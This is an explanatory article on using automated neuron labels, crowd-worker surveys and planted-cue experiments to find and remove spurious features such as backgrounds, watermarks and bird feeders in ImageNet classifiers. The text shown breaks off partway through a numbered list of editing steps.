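# Finding and removing spurious features in image classifiers with automated neuron labels

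## Spurious features, neuron labels and the steps of an audit

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one name from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "fire engine". Most are now neural networks. Engineers train them on pictures that people have already sorted into classes, using an algorithm that adjusts the network's weights (the numbers inside it) until its answers match those classes. The training doesn't specify which parts of a picture the network should use. If the cows in the training pictures nearly always stand on grass, green ground predicts "cow" almost as well as a muzzle and four legs do, and the network may use either or both.

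Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, call a visual property core for a class if it is always part of the object's definition, and spurious if it tends to appear with the object without being part of it. For a cow, shape is core and grass is spurious. One of their own examples is fingers, a spurious feature of the class "band aid" in ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) uses "spurious" only for properties that the classifier has actually learned, and adds "harmful" for those that trigger the class on their own, as when a bird feeder with no bird near it is classified as "hummingbird". Singla and Feizi's wider definition suits an audit better because it leaves open whether the classifier uses the property, which the auditor has to find out.

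The cow example comes from a figure in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* by Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), which shows how ClarifAI, a commercial image-tagging service, tagged a few photographs. It tagged a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five tags for a cow at the seaside were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". These examples are anecdotal, but the paper also reports an experiment in which a classifier was trained on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras at ten locations, then tested on the same kinds of animal at those locations and at new ones. Its error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. Scenery explains only part of this difference. When each picture was cropped to a box around the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, so the rate at new locations was still more than double.

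*Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) tests the cow story more cleanly by keeping the task fixed and changing only the mix of training pictures, which show cows and birds on grass and water. A small standard network reached 59.9% test accuracy after training on pictures in which animal and background were correlated, and 80.2% after training on equal numbers of all four combinations.

### Why the average hides the problem

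Suppose a test set contains 1,000 photographs of cows (these figures are invented). In 950 of them the cow stands on grass, and the classifier gets 97% right. In the other 50 the cow stands on a beach, and the classifier gets 40% right. Its average accuracy is 0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 94%, which looks good. Even if it failed on every beach picture, the average would still be about 92%.

The usual remedy is to report worst-group accuracy. The tester splits the test pictures into groups, one for each combination of class and spurious feature, and reports the lowest accuracy of any group. In the invented cow example, this is 40%. A full test set that also included camels would have four groups: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand.

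Real figures are similar to the invented ones. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, so that most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. An ordinarily trained network classified 97.3% of the test pictures correctly on average, but only 60.0% in its worst group. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the task was to tell blond hair from dark and the spurious feature was gender. The figures there were 94.8% and 41.1%. Training accuracy did not reveal the problem, because the same networks classified at least 99.9% of the training pictures correctly in every group.

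Researchers still report this pair of numbers on the same two datasets, for example in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025). In that paper, one rival method had slightly higher worst-group accuracy on the original data but lost about 34.7% when the make-up of the minority group shifted, which is a reason not to treat worst-group accuracy as a guarantee.

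A larger problem is that worst-group accuracy requires group labels, which record whether the spurious feature is present in each picture, and nobody adds these labels for a feature they haven't thought of. A tester who never considered beaches would never compute the 40% figure. Neuron labels are attractive mainly because they might suggest features to check.

### Neurons and exemplar sets

Image networks are made of layers, and in the common convolutional kind each layer has tens to a few thousand channels. Each channel applies one small pattern detector across the whole picture and produces a grid of numbers that are high where the pattern occurs. In this literature, a "neuron" (or "unit") is one such channel, and its activation on a picture is a single number that summarises the grid, often the mean.

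To find out what a neuron responds to, a researcher runs a large collection of pictures, the probing set, through the network and keeps the ones with the highest activations. These form the neuron's exemplar set. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) uses 15 pictures per neuron and marks the regions in each where the neuron fired, defined as the top 1% of its activations. The marking is needed because a photograph of a cow in a meadow also contains sky, a fence and perhaps a farmer. The paper's opening example is a neuron in a scene-recognition network that fires on patches of grass near animals but not on grass without animals. An auditor of a cow classifier would want to know about a neuron like that, and a one-word label would not describe it properly.

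### Three ways to get a label

Captioning methods describe the exemplar set in words. Hernandez and colleagues trained their system, MILAN, on descriptions of 20,000 neurons, each described by three people. For a neuron with exemplar set E, it looks for the description d that maximizes log p(d | E) − λ log p(d). The first term is high when a person would probably describe those regions that way. The second penalizes phrases that people use about almost any neuron, and λ, set to 0.2, controls the size of the penalty. Later systems drop the special training and chain general-purpose models together. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), one model captions each top picture, a language model condenses the captions into five candidate labels, and an image generator draws ten pictures for each candidate. The choice among the five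 then depends largely on which label's pictures activate the neuron most. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the labelling model is given only text, a list of captions of image patches with an activation score beside each. The job can be hard, since in one such list a grassy field scores 5 out of 10 and a cloudy sky 6.

Matching picks a neuron's label from a list of words. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures to produce similar vectors for a picture and a fitting phrase. The method scores every probing picture against each of the 20,000 most common English words, records the neuron's activation on the same pictures, and picks the word whose scores best follow the activations. Plain cosine similarity worked badly for this comparison, probably because it gives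 too much weight to pictures that hardly activate the neuron, so Oikarinen and Weng prefer a measure that concentrates on the strongly activating ones. The method needs no annotation and labels every neuron in five layers of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, in four minutes.

In the newest approach, an agent investigates the neuron. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, a language model with vision that writes and runs short programs. MAIA often starts by fetching the 15 images that activate the neuron most, then generates new images or edits existing ones and measures the neuron's activation on each. Edits can separate features that always appear together in the top images. For example, removing the cow from a picture of a meadow shows whether the activation drops without it. Rott Shaham and colleagues add that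 a person still needs to watch MAIA for confirmation bias and for conclusions drawn from too few images.

### Selectivity and reliance

All three routes show the auditor what the neuron responds to, called its selectivity. Even a correct label does not establish whether the classifier's decisions depend on the neuron, called reliance.

Suppose farmers appear in many of the cow photographs and one neuron in the classifier responds to human faces. All 15 exemplars show faces, and the label "human faces" is correct. An auditor then sets that neuron's output to zero, which researchers call ablation, and runs the 1,000 test pictures again. If every prediction stays the same, the classifier does not rely on this neuron. The later layers may give its output almost no weight, or several other neurons may also respond to faces and make up for the loss. In the second case, the classifier may well rely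 on faces even though it does not need this neuron.

Neurons that are selective and idle do exist in real networks. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, gave each neuron a selectivity score,

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its mean activation on the class that excites it most and μ_rest its mean activation on all other classes. A neuron that fires for one class only scores 1, and one that treats all classes alike scores 0. They then ablated neurons and measured the damage. In a small network for handwritten digits the rank correlation between score and damage was 0.095, and many highly selective neurons hardly mattered. In networks for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less.

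Results like these led some researchers to doubt whether single neurons are worth studying. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reviews the dispute and adds an experiment that does not depend on ablation. Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity during training, and the networks largely performed as well without it, with some performing better.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) argued in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that the earlier work had averaged over too much. They ablated a neuron that responds to beds in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy dropped by 23% on the class "youth hostel" and by 15% on "bedroom". One class in 365 has little effect on an average, just as 50 beach cows in 1,000 do. Across the network's neurons, class selectivity predicted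 the largest drop in any single class fairly well. However, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a weak correlation, about −0.22, between selectivity and the change in the worst-hit class, with some selective neurons critical and many unimportant.

For an auditor, the practical lesson from Zhou and colleagues is to measure reliance class by class, and to ablate related neurons together as well as singly. When they removed the five neurons that mattered most to a class, its accuracy fell by 28% on average. Removing ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. The exchange between Morcos and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues may not fully carry over to neuron labels, because Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for classes, and a label like "grass" names a feature. Zhou and colleagues did find that how well a neuron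 matches a visual concept also correlated with damage to particular classes, though less strongly than class selectivity did.

Many labelling studies stop before this point. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, call earlier neuron descriptions "typically correlational, lacking behavioral validation".

### The audit in four steps

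An audit with neuron labels has four steps: label every neuron, pick out the neurons with suspicious labels, test whether the classifier relies on them, and edit the network. People make decisions at all four steps, though some are easy to overlook.

The labels are computed automatically, but a person chooses the layers, the probing images and, with the matching method, the list of words. Oikarinen and Weng tested how the word list and images affect the labels in a network's final layer, where the correct label for each neuron is the name of its class. With a list of 3,000 words, the similarity between the generated label and the class name was 0.42, where 1 is a perfect match. With 20,000 words it was 0.53, but it fell to 0.37 when the same list was used with small images from another collection instead of ImageNet images. Some labels will be wrong whatever the choices, and a wrong label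 can lead the auditor to examine the wrong neuron in later steps.

Human judgement matters most in picking out suspicious labels, because a label describes what a neuron responds to, not whether that feature is spurious. Grass is a core feature for a class like "lawn" but a spurious one for "cow", so people have to judge a neuron and a class together. One method is to search the labels for chosen words. To find neurons that respond to faces, Hernandez and colleagues searched for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth", then looked through the results by hand. A word search is quick, but it only finds features the searcher already thought of, which loses much of the advantage that neuron labels have over group labels. Alternatively, people can go through the neurons without a list of suspected features.

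Singla and Feizi ran that kind of review without generated labels. They showed paid online workers a neuron's five top pictures for a class, with the active regions highlighted, and asked whether the highlighted region belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each pair of neuron and class, and the majority decided. This process marked 160 of the 1,160 pairs as spurious, across 93 of the 232 classes in the study. The workers could judge only highlighted regions, and Singla and Feizi warn that the method may miss cues with no particular place in the picture, such as a person's gender or race.

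To reduce the cost of reviewing, they also did part of the reliance test first. In the last layer before the output, a neuron's contribution to a class is its activation times one weight, so they averaged that product over the pictures the network assigned to the class and sent only the top five neurons per class to the workers. This takes little computation, but it works only for that layer. For earlier layers, the auditor has to ablate neurons and run the classifier again.

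The choice of pictures can reverse the result of the ablation test. A grass neuron is useful on ordinary cow photographs, so removing it lowers accuracy there. Its harm appears only on cows away from grass, so the auditor has to find or make such pictures. The result also depends on the value that replaces the activation. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a neuron at its average activation did more damage than fixing it at zero. The auditor also has to decide how large a change counts as reliance.

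The simplest edit permanently sets the offending neurons to zero. Another keeps the neurons that passed and refits only the last layer on them. Both involve a trade-off. Suppose removing the grass neurons from the invented cow classifier lowers its accuracy on grass from 97% to 94% and raises its accuracy on beaches from 40% to 60%. Worst-group accuracy rises by 20 points, while average accuracy falls from about 94% to about 92%. Whether that is an improvement depends on what share of the cows it will classify are on beaches, which can't be determined from the labels.

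## Surveys of neurons in trained ImageNet classifiers: faces, backgrounds and watermarks

Several groups have searched the neurons of ImageNet classifiers for spurious features that nobody planted there. Auditors would face networks like these in practice, but there is no list of the spurious features the networks contain, so a survey that finds none for a class may have missed some. Only one of the surveys below, the MILAN face audit, used automated text labels. In the three largest, people judged the features by looking at images, and the watermark studies used heatmaps or a numerical test of each neuron.

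### Face neurons in networks trained on blurred faces

Many ImageNet photographs have people in them. Blurring every face before training is one way to keep information about those people out of a network, and the makers of a blurred ImageNet published networks they had trained this way. Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN, their captioning method, to check whether these networks still had neurons for faces.

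They captioned the same selection of neurons in 12 of the networks trained on blurred faces and, for comparison, in ordinary ImageNet networks. They then ran the word search described earlier for "face" and four related words, and inspected every neuron it found. The exemplar sets for this step contained only unblurred pictures, so neurons in the networks trained on blurred faces could fire on clear faces.

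The ordinary networks had 213 face neurons in total, and the networks trained on blurred data had 142, a third fewer. Some of the remaining neurons seemed to prefer women's faces or Asian faces, though they also fired on other faces.

The comparison between the two counts is probably more reliable than either count alone, because the search would miss a neuron captioned "people" in both sets of networks. The demographic preferences are less certain, since they rest on a person's reading of 15 pictures per neuron, and similar faces can also share hair, lighting or pose.

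The audit shows what these neurons respond to, but not that any prediction used them. Hernandez and colleagues had a method that could have settled this. Elsewhere in the same paper, they captioned every neuron in ResNet-18, a small ImageNet network, and deleted neurons 2% at a time in an order set by the captions. Compared with random deletion, accuracy fell faster when they started with neurons whose captions had many adjectives or prepositions, and more slowly when they started with neurons whose captions mixed very different words, such as a neuron that fires on dog faces and cupcakes. That experiment grouped neurons by the wording of their captions, and they did not report a similar deletion for the face neurons. They did delete neurons by subject in a separate test with planted text.

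The auditors suspected faces from the start, so the audit is also weak evidence that labels expose unsuspected problems. The only finding they were not already looking for was the possible preference for women's or Asian faces.

### Crowd workers as judges

The best evidence on backgrounds and accompanying objects comes from surveys with human judges. These surveys can also be used to check automated labels, since an audit based on accurate labels should find roughly what the judges found.

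Singla and Feizi ran the review described earlier, in which crowd workers marked 160 of 1,160 neuron-class pairs as spurious. They took the neurons from a ResNet-50 made robust by adversarial training, which means training on pictures that an algorithm has slightly altered to cause mistakes. Robust networks are less accurate on normal photographs than ordinary ones, but their last-layer neurons tend to correspond to things people can recognise.

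Robust networks allow another visual aid, the feature attack. An algorithm alters a picture to raise one neuron's activation. In a robust network this produces changes a person can see, while in an ordinary network it produces only speckle. The feature attack helps when a heatmap is ambiguous. One neuron's heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the feature attack showed that the neuron responded to the wires. The workers saw the altered pictures beside the highlighted pictures that activated the neuron most, along with a description of the class and three sample photographs of it.

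Singla and Feizi then measured harm in four ordinary networks. For each pair of neuron and class, they took the 65 training pictures of the class that activated the neuron most and used the heatmap m as a soft mask. They added random noise z to each picture x, mostly in the masked region:

x + σ (z ⊙ m),

where σ sets the strength of the noise and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. If accuracy drops when the noise covers the water around a duck, the network was using the water. This only works if the neuron tracks the same thing in all 65 pictures, so they ran a second crowd study, in which workers confirmed it for 152 of the 160 spurious pairs.

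The class "drake" gave the clearest result. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of these pictures correctly. Noise on any one of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any one of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. This count is lenient because it compares the most damaging spurious feature with the least important core one. The averages are more informative, and across all four networks they show that noise on spurious regions lowered accuracy by about as much as noise on core regions.

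Singla and Feizi examined only five neurons per class. They probably missed some spurious features at lower ranks, because these features were more common at ranks four and five than at ranks one to three. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", workers judged all five neurons to be spurious.

### Ranking ImageNet's own pictures

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, including Singla and Feizi, extended this review to all 1,000 classes in *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022). They found that 630 of 5,000 neuron-class pairs were spurious, and these pairs covered 357 classes.

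For the classes that Singla and Feizi had not covered, 137 workers completed about 140 tasks each, at ten cents a task. They made roughly 19,200 judgements for about $1,920, which is about 240 hours of work at the average pay of $8 an hour. Some verdicts were close. For one neuron and the class "Alpine ibex", two workers said the highlighted region was the animal, two said it was background and one said it was a separate object, so the pair counted as spurious by three votes to two.

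Wang and colleagues dropped the noise test. Noise produces pictures unlike any that a network would meet, the result depends on the noise level, and some newer networks train on noisy pictures and so hardly react to it. Instead they sorted ImageNet's own pictures by how much of the spurious feature each one contains. For a picture x of class c, the score is

spuriosity(x, c) = average over i in S(c) of (r_i(x) − μ_ic) / σ_ic.

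S(c) is the set of neurons that workers marked as spurious for class c, r_i(x) is the activation of neuron i on picture x, and μ_ic and σ_ic are the mean and standard deviation of that activation over the class. Dividing by the standard deviation stops one strongly firing neuron from dominating the average. For "otter", the highest-ranked pictures show otters in water and the lowest-ranked show otters on land.

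The spurious gap measures harm as accuracy on a class's ten highest-ranked validation pictures minus accuracy on its ten lowest-ranked. All 89 networks that Wang and colleagues tested did worse when the spurious feature was missing, by 10 to 30 points on average over the 357 classes. With ten pictures at each end, a single network's gap for a single class moves in steps of ten points, so the averages are more reliable than individual gaps. The lowest-ranked pictures may also be harder for other reasons, such as an odd angle or a half-hidden animal.

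The gaps varied 3.1 times as much between classes as between networks, and the class-by-class gaps of two networks correlated at 0.69 on average. Wang and colleagues conclude that the training data matter more than the training method. Consistent with this, the gaps of CLIP models used without any ImageNet training correlated least with those of the other models. Auditors can therefore use neurons in one easily interpreted network to find possible problems in others. The robust networks had larger gaps than their accuracy on the top-ranked pictures would predict, so a survey of a robust network is likely to overstate how much an ordinary one relies on a feature.

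#### Features that are spurious for one class and core for another

In 15.7% of the classes the gap was negative, meaning networks did worse when the spurious feature was present. The class "car wheel" is an extreme case, with accuracy 54.2 points lower on the highest-scoring pictures. Its spurious feature is the body of the car, and ImageNet has many car classes. Networks often assign a photograph of a whole car labeled "car wheel" to one of those classes, which is a reasonable answer. Wang and colleagues checked the five classes with the most negative gaps and found that 80% of the high-scoring pictures contained objects from several classes, against 8% of the low-scoring ones.

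Of the spurious features they found, 63.8% were core features for some other class, which is a serious problem for removing them by setting neurons to zero. If an auditor deletes a car-body neuron to repair the "car wheel" class, the classifier gets worse at recognizing every car class.

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by retuning only the last layer and leaving the neurons unchanged. For each of the 357 classes, they trained the last layer on the 100 training pictures with the lowest spuriosity, stopping once the gap fell below 5%. In five networks of different kinds, this reduced the gap by 10 to 20 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retuning on 100 random pictures per class did not close the gap, and retuning on pictures that the network had misclassified narrowed it only slightly and lowered accuracy more. However, the same neurons ranked both the training and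 test pictures, so the result doesn't show whether the method works for spurious features that these neurons don't detect.

#### A cue that the benchmark's users had not looked for

Wang and colleagues kept the robust ImageNet network fixed and trained only a new last layer for two standard tests, Waterbirds and the CelebA hair-colour task. On Waterbirds they found neurons for the background, the known spurious cue. On CelebA, where the known cue is gender, they also found face neurons that responded most to pictures of people of one race and least to pictures of people of another. A network could therefore be associating brown skin with brown hair, and would then probably fail on blond people with brown skin. Wang and colleagues believe that nobody had reported this before.

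They found it by looking at pictures, without text labels, and they inferred the failure on blond people with brown skin but did not measure it. It is still the best example in these surveys of auditors using neurons to find something that a widely used benchmark's group labels leave out. With the same shortcut, they found more cues in UTKFace, a set of face photographs not built to test for spurious features: a suit and tie for "male", the colour pink for "female" and glasses for "Indian".

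### The bird feeder that the neurons missed

*Spurious Features Everywhere*, by Yannic Neuhaus and three colleagues at the University of Tübingen, covers the same 1,000 classes but uses directions (weighted combinations of neurons) instead of single neurons. Neuhaus and his colleagues object that the five most important neurons for a class often show nearly the same thing. For "hummingbird", the top five neurons in Singla and Feizi's network all had similar top pictures, and none of them revealed that many hummingbirds in ImageNet are at a feeder. A feeder is visible in about 15% of that class's training photographs, and part of one in another 15%.

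The method starts from the same product of activation and weight that Singla and Feizi used to pick their neurons. If φ(x) is the list of last-layer activations for picture x and w_k the list of weights leading to class k, the contributions are

ψ_k(x) = w_k ⊙ φ(x).

Over all training pictures of the class, some of these contributions rise and fall together. Several neurons may be high when a feeder is in the frame and low when it isn't. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, finds the directions v_1, v_2, … along which the contributions vary most. The share of direction l in the class score is

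α_l(x) = ⟨1, v_l⟩ ⟨ψ_k(x) − ψ̄_k, v_l⟩,

where ψ̄_k is the class average, ⟨ , ⟩ is the sum of products and 1 is a list of ones. If you add up α_l(x) over all directions and add a constant, you get exactly the score that the network gave to class k. Nothing is lost in the translation, which matters later for the repair.

For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 directions with the most variation. For each direction, an algorithm started from a plain grey picture and changed it, within a limit, to make α_l as large as possible. They kept the ten directions whose synthetic pictures the network assigned to the class with the most confidence. If the network confidently classifies a synthetic picture of a feeder as a hummingbird, the feeder alone is enough to trigger the class.

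A machine learning researcher then looked at the synthetic picture, the five training pictures with the highest α_l, and heatmaps for all six. The researcher marked the direction as spurious if the synthetic picture mainly showed something other than the class object, the training pictures consistently contained that thing, and the heatmaps mostly highlighted areas outside the object. This took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours in total. The researcher marked 337 directions, and a second person removed 15 of them, leaving 322 across 233 classes.

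Human review of all ImageNet classes takes thirteen hours, plus the second person's check. This weakens one argument for automated labels, that human review does not scale. Wang and colleagues similarly estimate 30 to 40 seconds per class with a suitable interface. Review is this fast only because an automatic filter first reduces the candidates to five or ten per class. Labels might save more time in earlier layers, where such filters don't work.

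#### Testing harm with real photographs

Neuhaus and colleagues tested for harm more strictly than the other surveys did. They sorted the 9 million photographs of OpenImages, a public collection, by α_l and looked for pictures that contained the spurious feature without the class object. Four ImageNet networks, three of them ordinary, all classified graffiti as "freight car" and plants as "koala". They classified bees on a feeder as "hummingbird", even though "bee" is an ImageNet class. ImageNet's own test set can't expose most of these errors, because it contains no pictures labelled, for example, "feeder without a bird". It can expose errors when two classes share a feature. Jets of water appear in pictures of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so networks misclassify many fountains.

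The Spurious ImageNet dataset contains 75 photographs for each of 100 of the features. The score for each class is an AUC, which measures how well a network's confidence separates these photographs from real test pictures of the class. It is the chance that a randomly chosen real picture gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen spurious one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 0.851 and the robust network 0.630. Each photograph had to fool at least two of four chosen networks to be included, so the scores measure how networks handle difficult examples, not how often such pictures come up in use.

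The two lists of spurious features differ considerably. For 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, the neuron survey had reported no spurious feature. The neuron survey flagged more classes overall, 357 against 233, largely because it had a weaker criterion, which usually required only that the heatmap fall outside the object. Neuhaus and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset may favour features that only their method found. When they ran both methods on the same robust network, with five candidates per class and the weaker criterion, directions still revealed more spurious features than single neurons did. This makes it difficult to score automated labels against human judgement, since a label-based audit could miss half the items on one list and match the other quite well.

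#### SpuFix

Because the class score is an exact sum of the α_l, removing a spurious feature takes one subtraction. SpuFix replaces the score f_k(x) with

f_k(x) − Σ max{α_l(x), 0},

where the sum runs over the directions marked as spurious for class k. The feeder can then no longer raise the score for "hummingbird". Its absence can still lower the score, since the method leaves negative contributions alone. The edit applies to one class at a time, so it avoids the car-wheel problem: a feature that is spurious here and core elsewhere keeps its influence elsewhere. It also needs no retraining and no new labels.

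To transfer the edit to another network, SpuFix finds the direction in that network whose activity over the class's training images varies most closely with α_l, then removes the positive part of that activity. The results for several networks are below.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy, before → after | Mean AUC on Spurious ImageNet, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 (used for the survey) | 57.4% → 56.8% | 0.630 → 0.763 |
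| ResNet-50 | 81.2% → 81.2% | 0.851 → 0.860 |
| ResNet-101 | 82.8% → 82.8% | 0.748 → 0.795 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% → 87.1% | 0.882 → 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 87.0% → 87.0% | 0.910 → 0.913 |
| EVA-G CLIP | 89.8% → 89.8% | 0.919 → 0.925 |

The edit barely lowers accuracy, but it mostly brings little benefit outside the network used for the survey. The 0.6-point loss in the robust network is partly a good sign, because the object is often missing from the cropped test images for classes such as "puck", and the network had been relying on the surroundings to classify them.

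More varied training data helped more than the SpuFix edit. A vision transformer (a network that splits a picture into patches) scored 0.850 after training on ordinary ImageNet, and SpuFix raised that only to 0.859. The score was 0.917 when training had started on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version with many more classes. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus are separate classes in ImageNet-21k, so training on it encourages a network to distinguish a feeder from a hummingbird.

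### Watermarks

The best-known naturally occurring spurious cue in ImageNet is a watermark of Chinese characters. It appears in training images of several classes, and "carton" is the usual example. Carton images often have the characters across the middle, and often a web address or date in the bottom right corner.

*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) credits an earlier study with finding that VGG16, a widely used and publicly available network, predicts "carton" from Chinese characters in watermarks. That study used a method called SpRAy, which computes a heatmap for each prediction and groups similar heatmaps for a person to inspect. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) attribute the link between watermarks and "carton" to Christopher Anders and colleagues (2022) and Zhiheng Li and colleagues (2022). They also cite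 Li's group for the finding that adding transparent Chinese watermarks to ImageNet's validation images lowered accuracy by 10.6% on average.

Bykov and colleagues tested whether "carton" was the only class affected. They started with 1,000 ImageNet pictures and removed two that already had Chinese watermarks. They made four altered copies of each remaining picture by adding seven random characters at a random position, with one copy each for Chinese, Latin and Hindi script and one for digits. They then ran the clean and altered pictures through 20 standard networks. For each output class and each last-layer neuron, they computed an AUC, which measures how reliably the activation separates watermarked pictures from clean ones. Because a neuron's activation can also fall in response to a watermark, they scored it by max(A, 1 − A), where A is the AUC.

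Chinese characters changed the class scores far more than the other scripts did. The classes most sensitive to Latin letters or digits were ones like "web site" and "book jacket", for which text is a reasonable clue. The classes most sensitive to Chinese characters included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which have nothing to do with text. Nearly all the networks had sensitive output classes, and GoogLeNet had 285 out of 1,000. Sensitivity was measured by AUC, which can be high even if a watermark raises a class's score too little to change the network's answer, as long as it does so on almost every picture. Some classes reacted to the absence of a watermark, which nobody had reported before.

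Many engineers reuse an ImageNet network by freezing it and training a new last layer for their own task. Bykov and colleagues did this with DenseNet-161 on Caltech-256, a set of pictures of everyday objects, but left out the neurons most sensitive to Chinese characters. Dropping the top 0.5% greatly reduced the new network's sensitivity to watermarks, and dropping up to 10% did not noticeably hurt accuracy. This resembles the last step of an audit with neuron labels, except that they chose the neurons by AUC. The AUC test only works for someone who already suspects watermarks and can draw them.

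SpRAy doesn't need that suspicion, but a person has to go through the groups of heatmaps, and it can miss a mark that changes shape or position from picture to picture. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) tries to avoid both requirements. For every neuron in a layer, it collects or generates the pictures that activate that neuron most strongly, then compares neurons by how they respond to one another's pictures. A neuron unlike all the others in its layer is an outlier, and the idea is that a watermark detector will stand out among detectors for fur and wheels. The paper reports that outliers in common vision networks often corresponded to spurious concepts. The method doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular feature in advance, but it also doesn't label the neurons it finds, so a person still has to work out what each outlier responds to. It would also miss a grass detector in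 a network that sorts animals, because such a neuron wouldn't look out of place there.

*SwordBench* (2026) uses watermarks in a controlled test. It takes ten ImageNet classes, including "tractor", "goldfish" and "pizza", and adds a watermark assigned to the class to each training image, so the experimenters know which cue the network could have learned.

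## Experiments that plant a cue and remove the labelled neurons

The surveys could not show how many spurious features they had missed. An experimenter who plants a cue knows at least one feature to check for. They can make test images in which that cue points to the wrong class, then measure whether removing neurons makes the network rely on it less.

Two experiments of this kind used neuron labels to edit a network. In 2022, Hernandez and colleagues printed class names on training pictures and deleted neurons whose MILAN labels mentioned text. In 2024, Rott Shaham and colleagues had their agent, MAIA, sort a dog classifier's neurons into useful and spurious ones, then refitted the last layer using only the useful ones. Both networks improved on hard test pictures, though by different amounts and with different kinds of help.

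### Why MILAN prefers specific descriptions

As described earlier, MILAN picks the description d of an exemplar set E that scores highest on log p(d | E) − λ log p(d). If λ is 1, this score is the pointwise mutual information between the description and the exemplar set. By Bayes' rule,

log p(d | E) − log p(d) = log p(E | d) − log p(E).

Because p(E) is the same for every candidate description, the highest-scoring description is the one that makes these image regions most probable. "Objects" scores badly because it fits the regions of almost any neuron and so makes no particular set probable, whereas "printed words" fits few neurons and scores well on those.

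In practice λ = 1 produced clumsy phrases, because p(d) penalises ordinary words like "the" as well as vague ones. Hernandez and colleagues therefore set λ to 0.2. A little algebra shows what that does. The score is equal to

0.8 log p(d | E) + 0.2 [log p(d | E) − log p(d)],

so four-fifths of it is ordinary captioning and one-fifth is mutual information. The table shows the effect on two candidate descriptions of the same neuron, with invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

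| Description | p(d given E) | p(d) | Captioning alone | MILAN's score, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "colourful objects" | 0.04 | 0.02 | −3.22 | −2.44 |
| "printed words" | 0.02 | 0.0005 | −3.91 | −2.39 |

Captioning alone picks the vague label "colourful objects", which people would be twice as likely to use for these regions as "printed words". MILAN narrowly picks "printed words". People use that phrase 40 times less often than "colourful objects" across all neurons, and 40 to the power 0.2 is about 2.1, so MILAN still picks it when it is up to 2.1 times less likely for this neuron.

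A small captioning network estimates p(d | E) from the exemplar set, and a small language model trained only on the text of the human descriptions estimates p(d). MILAN first collects 50 descriptions that the captioning network rates as probable, then reorders them by the weighted score. MILAN therefore can't choose a specific description that isn't among those 50, however well it fits.

Hernandez and colleagues compared the labels with human descriptions on four networks, each time leaving the tested network out of the training data. They used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. The penalty improved the labels on every network, with scores of 0.31 to 0.38 against 0.27 to 0.34 for captioning alone. People describing the same neuron scored only 0.17 to 0.27 against one another, since there are many reasonable ways to describe 15 image regions. MILAN's labels were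 still plainer than people's, averaging 2.7 words against 4.5 and using a vocabulary of about 1,000 words against 4,600.

### Printed class names

The planted cue imitates a failure that Gabriel Goh and colleagues described in 2021, in which a model trained on pictures and text together classified an apple with "iPod" written on it as an iPod.

Hernandez and colleagues took ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 training pictures each. On half of the pictures in each class, they printed the correct class name in the top-left corner. They trained a new ResNet-18 on the training pictures, holding back 10% to decide when to stop training. The test set had 100 other pictures per class, all with a randomly chosen class name in the corner, which was usually wrong.

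Half of the training pictures had no text, so the network also had to learn what the objects look like. A network that relied only on the names would have scored about 10% on the test set. This one scored 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on clean pictures, so the misleading names lowered its accuracy by 11.1 points.

The edit had four steps:

1. MILAN labelled all 1,024 neurons in the first layer and the later blocks.
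2. Hernandez and colleagues selected every neuron whose label contained "text", "word" or "letter". There were 300 of them, nearly a third of the total.
3. They deleted each of the 300 on its own, measured how much accuracy fell on the held-back training pictures, and put the neurons in order, starting with the ones whose loss mattered least.
4. They deleted the neurons one after another in that order, without any retraining, and tracked accuracy on the test pictures with random names.

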